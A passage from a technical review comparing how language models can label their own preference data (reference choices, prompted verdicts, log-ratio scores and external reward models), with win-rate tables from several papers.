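| β | 0.1 | 0.01 or 0.1, whichever did better on AlpacaEval 2 |
| Doubtful labels | weaker training signal | no adjustment |

Several of these differences could outweigh the effect of the reference. For example, when Chen and colleagues trained Zephyr for one round without replay, it reached a length-controlled rate of 18.88% with the length penalty and 13.32% without it. That difference of 5.56 points is about four times the length-controlled gap between π_init and π_0 in Kim and colleagues' test.

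Comparing the total gains of SPA and DICE on Llama-3 would be misleading, because the two groups started from different versions of the model and neither tried the other's reference on its own version. Kim and colleagues applied SPA to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's instruction-tuned version. Two self-labelled rounds raised its length-controlled rate by only 0.86 points over the seed-trained model, from 24.17% to 25.03%, although its raw rate rose from 25.39% to 34.84%. DICE added 9.35 length-controlled points to its Llama-3 model. Taken alone, these length-controlled gains would suggest that the previous iterate is by far the better reference, which is the opposite of the result of the controlled test on Mistral-7B.

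A more direct test would measure how accurate the labels are under each reference. Chen and colleagues compared labels from the log-ratio score with labels from GPT-4o, but they used pairs from the first round, where both references are the same model. Kim and colleagues don't report how often the two references gave different labels in their second round. If the references disagreed on only a few pairs, even much more accurate labels on those pairs would have little effect on the win rate.

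### Whether replay makes up for the dropped seed round

DICE may work well enough with the previous iterate as its reference because replay keeps a direct effect of trusted labels in the score, which restores some of the effect that this reference removes. Neither paper tests this inference.

The Zephyr results partly fit this explanation. Without replay, Zephyr's length-controlled rate was 18.88% after the first round and did not improve in the second. When replayed pairs made up half of the data, the rate rose from 19.03% to 20.71% in the second round. But the benefit didn't grow steadily with the amount of replay. The best rate was 17.87% when replayed pairs made up a quarter of the data and 16.90% when they made up three quarters, both lower than without replay.

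Llama-3 gained little from replay. Its best length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 rate was 26.93% without replay and 27.55% when replayed pairs made up a tenth of the data, and its Arena-Hard score was 39.1% in both cases. Larger shares were harmful, and the AlpacaEval 2 rate fell to 23.59% when half the data was replayed. Replay is also unlikely to fully replace the missing term, because a tenth of the data is only 960 trusted pairs per round, compared with about 60,000 in the DPO stage that the score leaves out.

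Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation, that a stronger model writes better responses and so needs fewer old pairs. Replay could also help Zephyr by training it on good data, without making it a better judge. Separating these possibilities would require running DICE's second round twice without replay, once with the supervised model as the judging reference and once with π_0. If replay mainly compensates for the dropped term, the run with the supervised model should do clearly better.

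### A later rerun of SPA

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, reran SPA as a baseline for their own method, SSPO. They used 1% or 10% of UltraFeedback's pairs (611 or 6,113) and obtained these length-controlled win rates:

| Starting model and share of labels | DPO | SPA | SSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, 1% | 17.0 | 18.2 | 26.7 |
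| Mistral-7B-Instruct, 10% | 18.0 | 19.1 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 1% | 12.1 | 13.4 | about 15 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 10% | 13.0 | 14.5 | 20.7 |

SPA beat plain DPO in every row, but only by 1.1 to 1.5 points. In Kim and colleagues' main experiment on Mistral, two self-labelled rounds had added 7.2 points. Lee and colleagues' rerun was not an exact replication. For Mistral, they started from a different model, set β to 0.01 instead of 0.1 and used a learning rate at least 20 times higher. They also trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged.

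Both groups found that SPA adds about one point to the length-controlled rate on Llama-3, but their scores differ widely. After DPO, the model scored 24.17% in Kim and colleagues' test and 12.1% to 13.0% in Lee and colleagues'. A gap this large suggests an important difference in the starting models, the training or the evaluation. The rerun supports the claim that self-labelling with SPA helps, but suggests a smaller benefit. It doesn't compare judging references.

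### Scores that never had a reference

SSPO itself scores responses without a reference model, using SimPO's average log-probability per token multiplied by β. It applies this score to about 20,800 existing answers from the dialogue dataset UltraChat, none of which is paired with another answer to the same prompt. During training, SSPO finds the threshold that best separates the scores of preferred and rejected responses in the labelled pairs. It then treats UltraChat answers above the threshold as good and those below it as bad. Training gives most weight to the labelled pairs at first and gradually shifts it to the UltraChat answers.

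SSPO outperforms SPA without a judging reference, but this does not show that removing the reference makes a better judge, because SSPO also changes the training loss and the source of the responses. SPA learns from the model's own responses, while SSPO learns from answers in an existing supervised fine-tuning dataset. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the trained model explains how to sew on a button in the same step-by-step format as an UltraChat answer that SSPO had labelled as good. Some of the improvement may therefore come from imitating good answers.

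The result is compatible with the low win rate Kim and colleagues measured for likelihood alone, because SSPO's judge, unlike SPA's, trains on the same quantity it uses to assign labels. Averaging over tokens also removes the automatic advantage of short responses.

A small experiment by Lee and colleagues compares the two kinds of score more closely. Each prompt contained ten random words, and the preferred response was the shortest word and the rejected response the longest. They trained GPT-2-small on 10, 50 or 100 such pairs. DPO, which uses a reference, then ranked 74.3%, 77.7% and 84.6% of new pairs correctly, while SimPO, which doesn't, ranked 76.2%, 77.6% and 81.7% correctly. The reference made little difference when the score matched the loss used to train the model. However, the task is far simpler than judging open-ended answers, and a preference for short words could interact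 with a score based on probability.

Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, used a supervised model to compute the average log-probability per token of both responses in each UltraFeedback pair. They compared the size of the gap between the two averages with the difference between the responses' quality scores from GPT-4. Pairs with a wide probability gap tended to have a clear difference in quality, even when the supervised model gave the worse response the higher probability. This finding may help to explain why likelihood alone did badly in SPA.

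This was useful for choosing training data. Diwan and colleagues measured the effect on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 scores answers to multi-turn questions out of 10. Mistral-7B scored 7.13 after DPO on the 70% of pairs with the widest gaps, compared with 6.96 after DPO on all pairs. One Llama model's score rose from 7.40 to 7.80 with only 31% of the pairs.

The size of the gap thus indicates how clear a preference is, but its direction does not reliably show which response is better. A judge that uses likelihood alone labels pairs by the gap's direction, and a large gap under the supervised model can outweigh what the model has learned from preference training. This is only a possible explanation for Kim and colleagues' result, because Diwan and colleagues used existing labelled pairs and a score averaged over tokens, and did not test self-labelling.

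## Asking the model for a verdict: fixed and updated prompted judges

A prompted judge needs no judging reference, but developers must still decide how to turn its answer into a label and whether to keep the judge fixed or update it with the model each round. There is little evidence on whether updating is better, because most experiments update the judge without running a fixed one for comparison.

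### From an answer in words to a label

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model score each response separately, out of 5. Under the grading prompt, the model added a point for each criterion the response met, starting with relevance and ending with expert quality. It wrote a justification of up to 100 words before giving the total. The researchers then paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt for training, and discarded the pair if the scores were equal.

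Ties are common because whole-number grades are coarse. When Yuan and colleagues prepared training examples for the judge, many responses received a 4, so they discarded some to balance the scores. During self-labelling, they sampled three verdicts per response and averaged them because the verdicts varied. Averaging also reduces ties, since it allows steps of a third of a point. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up with a smaller model, averages eleven verdicts. However, averaging can separate two responses only if the judge tends to grade them differently, and the differences are small once most grades approach 5.

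The wording of the prompt also affects how well the judge agrees with people. Yuan and colleagues also tried a 5-point prompt that asks the model to choose among described quality levels instead of adding up points. The same model ordered 65.1% of response pairs as human annotators had when given the additive prompt, and 26.6% when given the other.

Another format shows the judge two responses, marked A and B, and asks which is better. The program doesn't need a written verdict. It reads the probabilities that the model gives to "A" and "B" as the next token:

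P(A is better) = p("A") / (p("A") + p("B"))

This gives a graded preference and almost never an exact tie, but the order of the responses can decide the label. Suppose a judge's log-odds favour response 1 by 0.4 on quality, and whichever response comes first gains another 1.0. Response 1 then has an 80% chance of winning when it comes first and a 35% chance when it comes second. Averaging over both orders gives 58%, which restores the preference based on quality if the position bonus is the same both times.

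*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses "LLM-as-a-judge" to mean the log-probability of a response under the current model, rather than a verdict in words. This is the likelihood score without a reference, so the paper's guarantees don't carry over to prompted judges.

### A 70-billion-parameter model that grades itself

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, and had no seed round of DPO. They used human preferences to train the judge instead. A model fine-tuned only on instruction examples graded answers that people had written and ranked for the Open Assistant dataset, and the researchers kept the verdicts whose scores matched the human order. They trained the supervised model on these 1,630 examples and 3,200 ordinary instruction examples. That model wrote and graded four responses per prompt for the first self-labelled round, and the model trained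 in that round did the same for the second.

| | Without judge examples | Supervised model | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ordered as humans did (%) | 65.1 | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| Rank correlation with humans | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate (%) | not reported | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
| Average answer length | not reported | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

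The judge examples raised agreement with humans by 13.6 points, and the two self-labelled rounds added another 3.0. Those rounds contained no new judge examples, so Yuan and colleagues suggest the model judged better because it had become better at following instructions in general. The 3.0-point gain is plausible but uncertain, because the test set has only about 500 pairs and the standard error is therefore about 1.8 points.

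Training on judge examples also made the loop practical. Without it, the model often failed to follow the scoring format or gave nearly everything a 4. From the same number of new prompts, the researchers collected only 541 usable pairs in the first round and 429 in the second, compared with 3,964 and 6,942 with that training.

The win rate doubled, but the answers also became more than twice as long, and Yuan and colleagues report no length-controlled rate. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers themselves preferred the later models by growing margins, so GPT-4's bias toward longer answers probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Mathematics and logical reasoning improved least. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes self-rewarding methods as weak in mathematics and has the model judge individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers.

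These results don't show how much the updated judge contributed, because the second round used both a better writer and a new judge. Yuan and colleagues report no run in which the supervised model kept judging.

### Training the judge directly

If ordinary self-labelling improves judging only as a side effect, training the judge directly might improve it more. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* tests this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model first learns from Open Assistant judge examples, then writes seven responses to each of 5,000 prompts per round and grades each response eleven times. For the response whose grades vary most, the model compares pairs of its own verdicts and picks the one it considers more accurate. DPO then trains the model on pairs of responses and pairs of verdicts. The control run uses the same starting model and the same kind of self-grading but never trains on pairs of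 verdicts.

| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses only | 25.47 | 26.93 | 30.38 | 34.87 | 35.49 |
| Responses and verdicts | 25.47 | 27.85 | 32.66 | 35.45 | 39.44 |

The run that trained on verdicts was ahead in every round, though by only 0.58 points after the third. Its lead grew to 3.95 points in the fourth, when neither run was training on verdicts any more. The two runs were also set to favour short responses to different degrees in that round, so better judging may not explain the whole final gap.

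Verdict training had side effects. When the model compared two of its own verdicts, it chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Its preference for whichever verdict came first also grew, even though the researchers presented each pair in both orders and weighted the results to compensate. The judge's average grade rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, which made good responses harder to tell apart. The researchers trained on verdicts in only the first two rounds, and they say position bias prevented further improvement in the third.

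SELF-JUDGE, a method introduced in *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (2024), teaches one model to write and judge responses before the preference rounds begin. Its supervised fine-tuning data includes instructions to choose the better of two responses. The resulting model then judges new responses from a copy of itself as the copy trains. This needs no separate reward model, but the judge doesn't improve along with the copy.

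### A fixed and an updated judge in the same round

Kim and colleagues ran the missing comparison on a small scale, as a baseline for SPA. Their prompted judge was the supervised Mistral-7B model, fine-tuned further on comparisons built from the 2,000 seed pairs. It chose between A and B by token probability. In describing the judge, they don't mention a second pass with the order of the responses reversed.

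In the first run, this judge stayed fixed. In the second run, the researchers built a new judge for round 2 by fine-tuning the round-1 model on the same comparisons. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Judge | Length-controlled (%) | Raw (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, after round 1 | 8.88 | 8.01 |
| Prompted and fixed, after round 2 | 9.49 | 8.46 |
| Prompted and updated, after round 2 | 9.74 | 10.09 |
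| Log-ratio score (SPA), after round 2 | 15.46 | 19.91 |

Updating the judge added 0.25 points after length correction and 1.63 points before it. The standard error of the raw difference is about 1.4 points, by the same rough calculation as for SPA's judging references, so one run per judge can't establish that updating helped.

The test also gave updating little chance to help, because the updated judge was built from the round-1 model, which was no better than the model after DPO on the seed pairs. That model had a length-controlled rate of 9.03%. With the fixed judge, the rate was 9.28% after a third round. Prompted self-labelling at this size barely improved the model with either judge.

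The gap between the prompted judges and the log-ratio judge is much larger and is unlikely to be chance. The SPA row matches the average over three seed sets and appears to include self-refinement, which the prompted runs lack. Self-refinement explains little of the gap, since the log-ratio judge reached a length-controlled win rate of 15.08% without it. Both kinds of judge learned from the same 2,000 labels and started from the same supervised model, so the log-ratio score made better use of this small set of labels than prompting did.

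### Prompted judging after full preference training

The prompted judge did better in Chen and colleagues' experiments, where the starting models had already been through DPO on about 60,000 pairs. The researchers gave the judge no extra training, because these models could already follow its instructions. They asked for a score from 0 to 5. These are the AlpacaEval 2 results:

| Model and measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
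|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, length-controlled (%) | 12.69 | 15.36 | 14.14 |
| Zephyr, raw (%) | 10.71 | 17.81 | 17.89 |
| Llama-3, length-controlled (%) | 18.20 | 20.30 | 21.80 |
| Llama-3, raw (%) | 15.50 | 21.31 | 22.42 |

After two rounds, the length-controlled win rates were 6.57 points below DICE's for Zephyr and 5.75 points below for Llama-3. Chen and colleagues suspect that coarse scores limited Llama-3's improvement, since a six-grade scale can't distinguish between responses that are all fairly good.

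DICE and the prompted judge were probably not compared on equal terms. Chen and colleagues present the length penalty and the replay of outside-labelled pairs as refinements of DICE, and they mention tuning the amount of replay only for DICE. They mention neither refinement when describing the prompted baseline, so the baseline probably ran without them.

Zephyr's first round allows a fairer comparison. Without either refinement, DICE reached 13.32% length-controlled and 15.37% raw, about two points below the prompted judge on both measures. Adding only the length penalty raised these rates to 18.88% and 19.31%. If the prompted baseline lacked both refinements, DICE led in that round because it controlled length, not because its basic judge was better. Chen and colleagues didn't test a prompted judge with the same penalty.

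The second-round results also do not measure the benefit of updating the judge. A diagram in the paper shows the latest iterate as the prompted judge, but according to the text, the base model judges directly. Even if the judge did change, the experiment had no fixed judge for comparison.

### When the verdict contradicts the log-ratio score

A model trained with DPO can judge responses by prompted verdict or by log-ratio, and the two may disagree. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained Mistral-7B on its own prompted scores for three rounds. The model's verdicts disagreed with its log-ratio labels on 49.5%, 50.3% and 52.5% of newly written pairs after the first, second and third rounds.

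That disagreement rate is about what we would expect if one of the judges chose at random. If two judges are right with probabilities a and b and make independent errors, they disagree on a share a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) of pairs. When a is 0.5, this share is 0.5 for any value of b. Even two judges each right 70% of the time would disagree on 42% of pairs.

The disagreement was almost as high on the pairs the model had just trained on, falling only from 50.0% to 48.3% over the three rounds. DPO pushes the log-ratio score towards the labels in those pairs, which came from the previous round's verdicts, so the new verdicts contradicted about half of the old ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the judge may have improved and corrected its earlier mistakes, or that it never became reliable. Their accuracy tests make the second explanation more likely for this model. On RewardBench, a collection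 of response pairs with known labels, Mistral-7B's verdicts were right only about half the time, and its log-ratio labels were more accurate.

Zhou and colleagues' remedy, SCIR, trains the two judges to agree. At each training step, the current model labels a pair in both ways. The verdict is an average over two prompt wordings and both response orders. When either judge is at least moderately confident, an extra loss pulls the other towards its answer. The DPO loss applies only to pairs on which the two agree. These are the length-controlled win rates for Mistral-7B:

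| Source of labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted scores | 10.65 | 12.58 | 11.37 | 10.74 |
| Log-ratio score | 10.66 | 10.43 | 12.52 | 14.15 |
| Both judges, trained to agree (SCIR) | 10.81 | 14.51 | 18.49 | 24.92 |

Mistral-7B-Instruct showed a similar pattern. With prompted scores alone, its raw win rate rose from 16.14% to 28.44% over three rounds, but its length-controlled win rate rose only from 23.52% to 24.01%. Over the same rounds, its average answer grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. With SCIR, the length-controlled win rate rose from 22.06% to 35.02%.

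Agreement between judges can improve labels even when neither judge is good. If each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the labels they agree on are right 84% of the time. Training them to agree could undermine this by teaching them to make the same mistakes. The RewardBench results are somewhat reassuring, since the labels the two judges agreed on were more accurate than those of either judge alone. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the accuracy of these agreed labels rose over the rounds with SCIR and fell without it.

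SCIR also updates its judges more often than any other method, since it relabels pairs throughout each round. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the third round without either the relabelling or the agreement filter, the length-controlled rate was 22.43% instead of 24.92%. The filter may account for some or all of that difference. Removing the loss that trains for agreement lowered the rate similarly, to 22.69%. Each run still gained about four points over the second round, so neither component was essential at that stage, although both had helped produce the model the runs started from.

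In these experiments, Zhou and colleagues used the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct to score the examples that taught the prompted baseline to judge. Even with that help, prompted scores alone gave Mistral-7B almost no lasting improvement.

### Judging accuracy and model size

The table shows the percentage of response pairs that each judge ordered the same way as human annotators in held-out Open Assistant data. The judges are Yuan and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model and the 8-billion-parameter model in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*. The first column gives results for each model after it learned from judge examples and before any round of training on its own labels.

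| Judge | Before round 1 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 | – | – |
| Llama-3-8B, trained on responses only | 63.2 | 63.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 61.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, also trained on verdicts | 63.2 | 57.7 | 66.6 | 63.4 | 63.0 |

The larger model was the better judge from the start, and it was the only one whose accuracy rose steadily. The 8-billion-parameter model ended slightly below its starting accuracy in both runs. The two papers may count ties differently, but even with all ties removed, the smaller model never exceeded 68.3%. The developers of that method suspect that the later judges did less well on human-written answers because training had adapted them to the model's own answers. The judge's agreement with GPT-4 did improve on pairs it had picked as the best and worst of the starting model's responses, from 61.7% to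 64.4% without verdict training and to 64.5% with it.

The smaller model nevertheless gained ten length-controlled points when it trained on responses alone. A judge can produce such a gain without being very accurate. If errors are random, each wrong label cancels a right one, so a judge that is right 63% of the time leaves a net signal equal to 26% of its labels. The net signal is 60% at 80% accuracy and zero at 50%. This fits the failure of prompted scores on Mistral-7B, although real errors are not random, and a consistent preference for long answers doesn't cancel out.

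Size is only one possible reason for these differences. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B are similar in size, but Meta had trained the Llama model extensively to follow instructions before the experiment began. Llama 2 70B is from another generation and was trained on different supervised data. The experiments all used models released in 2023 and 2024, and none compared a fixed and an updated judge at two sizes within one model family. The main evidence for updating a prompted judge is therefore the three-point rise in accuracy at 70 billion parameters. At 7 or 8 billion, the measured benefit of updating without extra judge training is close to zero.

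## External reward models against self-judgement: win rates

In Kim and colleagues' main comparison, self-judgement beat an external reward model, even though the external model brought in preference labels that the model in training had never seen. The external model won in two other experiments, which trained both judges on the same labels.

### What an external judge adds and costs

PairRM, the external judge in Kim and colleagues' experiments, is a small model with 0.4 billion parameters. It was trained on about 500,000 pairs from six public preference datasets. About two thirds come from a summarisation dataset and Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. UltraFeedback, which supplied SPA's prompts, is another of the six, so PairRM had probably been trained on labelled answers to many of the prompts whose responses it later judged.

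PairRM reads two responses together and outputs a preference between them. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that it performs about as well as a reward model built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation when there are many candidates, since eight responses form 28 pairs. Dong and colleagues chose a reward model that scores each response alone, partly because it needs only eight evaluations to rank the same eight responses.

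A reward model of that type also has a much simpler output layer than a language model. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) compare the two for Pythia-1.4B in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. The scoring head multiplies the network's final internal representation, a list of 2,048 numbers, by 2,048 weights to get one score. The log-ratio score uses the language model's output layer, which has about 103 million weights, and adds up a log ratio for every token.

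To test the effect of this difference, Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of judge on pairs with randomly assigned winners. After three passes over the data, the log-ratio judge had memorised the random labels almost perfectly, while the explicit reward model still predicted them no better than chance. An explicit reward model may therefore be slower to fit labelling errors, though it would probably memorise them too with enough training, because the network beneath the scoring head is just as large.

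The main burden of using an external judge is the preference data, followed by the work of training the judge. Ye and colleagues report spending more than 2,000 GPU hours, mainly on tuning the data mixture and settings for their Bradley-Terry reward model. A ready-made judge like PairRM avoids that work and can even use less compute than self-judgement. PairRM has less than a tenth as many parameters as the language model, while the log-ratio score requires passing every response through two copies of that model. Kim and colleagues needed one to two hours on four GPUs to label responses to 10,000 prompts, about as long as generating them.

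### PairRM and SPA over three rounds

After the same seed round on 2,000 trusted pairs, Kim and colleagues trained Mistral-7B for three rounds with each judge. The PairRM run did not use self-refinement, so the fairest comparison is with a version of SPA that also leaves it out.

| Judge | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| (after the seed round) | 9.03 | 7.68 | 6.81 |
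| PairRM | 11.87 | 9.46 | 6.98 |
| Log-ratio score, no self-refinement | 14.41 | 19.91 | 6.86 |
| Log-ratio score, full SPA | 15.39 | 21.13 | 6.94 |

On AlpacaEval 2, full SPA beats PairRM by 3.52 points in length-controlled win rate and 11.67 points in raw win rate. Without self-refinement, SPA still leads by 2.54 and 10.45 points, so the choice of judge accounts for most of the difference.

On MT-Bench, PairRM scores slightly higher than both versions of SPA in the table, and it also led after the first two rounds. A third version of SPA, with a simpler form of self-refinement, scored 7.09. The three SPA versions differ by more than full SPA differs from PairRM, so there is no clear winner on MT-Bench.

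Kim and colleagues found little difference between the two judges after the first round. The AlpacaEval 2 lead appeared in the second round, and they attribute it to distribution mismatch, since PairRM stays fixed while the model's responses change.

Neither judge improved the length-controlled win rate in the third round. Kim and colleagues report 11.98% for the strongest baseline after two rounds. That baseline is almost certainly PairRM, because their prompted judges scored below 10%. If so, PairRM's rate barely changed, to 11.87%, in the third round.

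### A much smaller lead from the same starting model

By the second round, the two runs were improving different models, because each had already trained on its own judge's labels. The comparison of judging references avoids this problem, since every judge there labelled responses from the same π_1. In that comparison, PairRM reached a length-controlled win rate of 13.57%. Self-judgement was 0.16 points higher with the previous iterate as the reference and 1.51 points higher with π_init. Both gaps are smaller than the 2.61 points that separated SPA runs with different seed sets, so they are at most weak evidence that self-judgement is better once length is taken into account.

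The leads in raw win rate are larger (3.94 points with the previous iterate and 5.84 with π_init), probably because the log-ratio judges led to longer answers. The three-round results show the same pattern, with PairRM's raw win rate 2.41 points below its length-controlled rate and SPA's 5.74 points above its own.

Kim and colleagues also tested a version of SPA that subtracts a length penalty from the score when labelling pairs. After two rounds, its answers averaged 2,448 characters, compared with 2,749 without the penalty, and its length-controlled win rate was 14.46%, compared with 16.23%. SPA still led the PairRM run at the same stage by about 2.5 points after this modest cut in length. However, the penalised answers were still long, and this version also used self-refinement.

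Using PairRM to label the second round gave a higher win rate when training started from SPA's π_1 (13.57%) than when PairRM had also labelled the first round (about 11.98%). SPA's first round may have produced a better model to build on, or the 1.6-point difference may be chance. The size of SPA's lead after two rounds depends heavily on which PairRM run it is compared with.

Dong and colleagues cite a much stronger model trained iteratively with PairRM's labels, a Mistral model from Snorkel AI that reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.4%. PairRM can therefore produce better results than it did in Kim and colleagues' experiment, which sampled only two responses per prompt, so any judge had to choose between two answers that might be equally poor.

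SPA's lead may also depend on the number of seed labels. When it started from 0.8% of UltraFeedback's labels, its length-controlled win rate after two rounds was 10.36%, below the 11.98% for PairRM, whose run started from about four times as many. A smaller seed set would also weaken the starting model in PairRM's run, but it would not make PairRM a worse judge. A team with only a few hundred trusted pairs may therefore do better with an external judge, although Kim and colleagues didn't run PairRM with the smaller seed sets.

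### When both judges learn from the same pairs

Kim and colleagues' experiment compares judges with different training data, sizes and output layers. To isolate the effect of the scoring head, both judges need the same training pairs. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, ran such a test with Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model. They trained an explicit reward model on UltraFeedback and, separately, trained Gemma-2B on the same dataset with DPO to obtain a log-ratio judge. Each judge then labelled new responses for two rounds, using the prompts from *RLHF Workflow*. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval:

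| Judge | Gemma-2B | After DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 5.88 | 10.09 | 13.56 | 13.86 |
| Log-ratio score | 5.88 | 10.09 | 11.02 | 11.13 |

The explicit reward model added 3.77 points to the DPO model, and the log-ratio score added 1.04. The gap of 2.73 points is moderate evidence that the explicit reward model is the better judge. Lin and colleagues report one run per judge, and the choice of 805 test prompts alone could shift the gap by one or two points.

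The log-ratio judge in Lin and colleagues' experiment was the DPO model from before the first round. Unlike SPA's judge, it stayed fixed, so the result is evidence against a fixed log-ratio judge. An updated one might have done better or worse.

### The 2026 comparison

Zhang and colleagues found a larger advantage for the explicit judge. They used short dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, with about 4,700 prompts for training and 2,500 for testing. They used a "gold" reward model built on Mistral-7B in place of human annotators. It relabelled the training pairs under the Bradley-Terry formula and later scored the trained models' responses.

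The model being trained was Pythia-2.8B, after supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. The explicit judge started from the same checkpoint, with a scoring head replacing the output layer. Training ran for three rounds, each using a third of the prompts. In each round, the current model wrote eight responses per prompt, and DPO trained it on the responses the judge ranked best and worst.

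The final win rate was 72.69% with the explicit judge and 66.76% with the log-ratio score. The first figure is the average of 84.30% against the "Base" responses, apparently those of the supervised model, and 61.09% against the "Chosen" responses, apparently the preferred ones in the dataset. Zhang and colleagues give only the combined figure for the log-ratio judge. These percentages are not comparable with AlpacaEval 2 win rates, which are measured against a far stronger opponent.

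With 2,500 test prompts, the choice of prompts is very unlikely to explain a gap of 5.93 points. Zhang and colleagues don't report repeated runs for this comparison, so differences between training runs could still contribute to the gap.

Ordinary DPO on the original pairs reached 63.26%. Three rounds of self-labelling added 3.5 points, and replacing the self-judge with an explicit judge added another 5.9, so in this experiment the choice of judge mattered more than the move from old responses to new ones.

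Going by the formula that Zhang and colleagues give for the log-ratio score, the judge's reference was the supervised model. Training appears to have started from the same model, since the explicit-judge run beat the "Base" responses on only 53.04% of prompts after one round. A supervised model measured against itself gives every response a score of zero, so the first-round judge must have been a different model, most likely the one that DPO had produced from the original pairs. Zhang and colleagues don't state whether they updated the judge between rounds, but they may have kept that model for all three, as in Lin and colleagues' experiment.

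The two judges may also have had unequal training. Zhang and colleagues say in their main text that the settings were the same, but their appendix lists a learning rate ten times higher for the explicit judge than for DPO. Each judge made only one pass over a small dataset, so the log-ratio judge may have learned less. This objection applies less to Lin and colleagues, who also used a lower learning rate for DPO but tuned the settings of both judges and gave DPO two passes over the data instead of one.

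### Does the gold model favour the explicit judge?

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the gold model both labels the training pairs and picks the winners, so the win rates measure how well each judge passes on the gold model's preferences. Rafailov and colleagues proved that the log-ratio score can represent any Bradley-Terry reward, so the Bradley-Terry form is not an obstacle for it in principle.

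The gold model's architecture is a more plausible source of bias. Like the explicit judge, it is a language model with a scoring head, so both may pick up similar surface features of a response and make similar mistakes. This experiment counts a shared mistake as a success, though human evaluators might not reward it.

Zhang and colleagues partly address the concern by replacing the gold model with a prompted Mistral-7B judge. They compared three sources of labels for their own method, DP3O, which trains once on existing pairs and uses a judge's probabilities as soft labels instead of naming one winner. The trained model won 77.1% of comparisons when the labels came from an explicit reward model, 74.8% when they came from a language model fine-tuned to give verdicts, and 70.4% when they came from a language model that was only prompted. The explicit reward model therefore kept its lead when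 the gold model was not the evaluator. But the test included no log-ratio judge and no repeated rounds, so it doesn't show whether the gap between the 72.69% and 66.76% results would also remain.

Lin and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on this point because a prompted GPT-4 model picked the winners, and the explicit judge still did better. A bias towards scoring heads may have widened the gap in Zhang and colleagues' test, but is unlikely to be its only cause.

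The explicit judge also needs reasonably clean labels. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels, iterative training with the explicit judge reached an average win rate of 54.40%. When they flipped 45%, the average fell to 11.33%, far below the 37.62% for ordinary DPO on the same noisy pairs. The final model beat the "Base" responses on only 16.76% of prompts, so three rounds of training left it much worse than the model it started from. The test didn't include the log-ratio judge, which might have failed in the same way.

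### Why the experiments disagree

| | Kim and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2B | Pythia-2.8B |
| Explicit judge | PairRM, 0.4 billion parameters | separate reward model | Pythia-2.8B with a scoring head |
| Pairs behind the explicit judge | about 500,000 from six datasets | UltraFeedback | about 4,700 |
| Pairs behind the log-ratio judge | 2,000 from UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | probably the same 4,700 |
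| Log-ratio judge updated | every round | no | probably not |
| Evaluator | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 | the gold reward model |
| Better judge | log-ratio score | explicit | explicit |

The log-ratio judge won only where it was updated every round. This fits Kim and colleagues' view that a judge should change along with the model, but other differences could explain the pattern equally well. PairRM is far smaller than the model whose answers it judged, whereas Zhang and colleagues' explicit judge was the same size as the model being trained. Much of PairRM's training data also concerned summaries rather than general requests.

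A fourth run using a log-ratio judge that is replaced after every round, in the set-up of either Lin and colleagues or Zhang and colleagues, would help to separate these explanations. If the gap between the log-ratio and explicit judges is due to updating, most of it should disappear in that run.

### How much the choice of external judge matters

All three head-to-head tests used fairly weak explicit judges. Dong and colleagues (2024) trained a stronger one, a Bradley-Terry reward model built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using a broad collection of public preference data. It picked the better response in 65.1% of the hard chat pairs in RewardBench, compared with 44.3% when they prompted Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself to choose.

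They then trained their own supervised version of Llama-3-8B for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. To test how much the judge mattered, they repeated the training with UltraRM-13B, an older and larger reward model, and with a length penalty on their own reward model's scores.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 10.2 | 5.6 |
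| DPO on existing pairs | 22.5 | 22.4 |
| Iterative DPO, UltraRM-13B | 20.7 | 24.3 |
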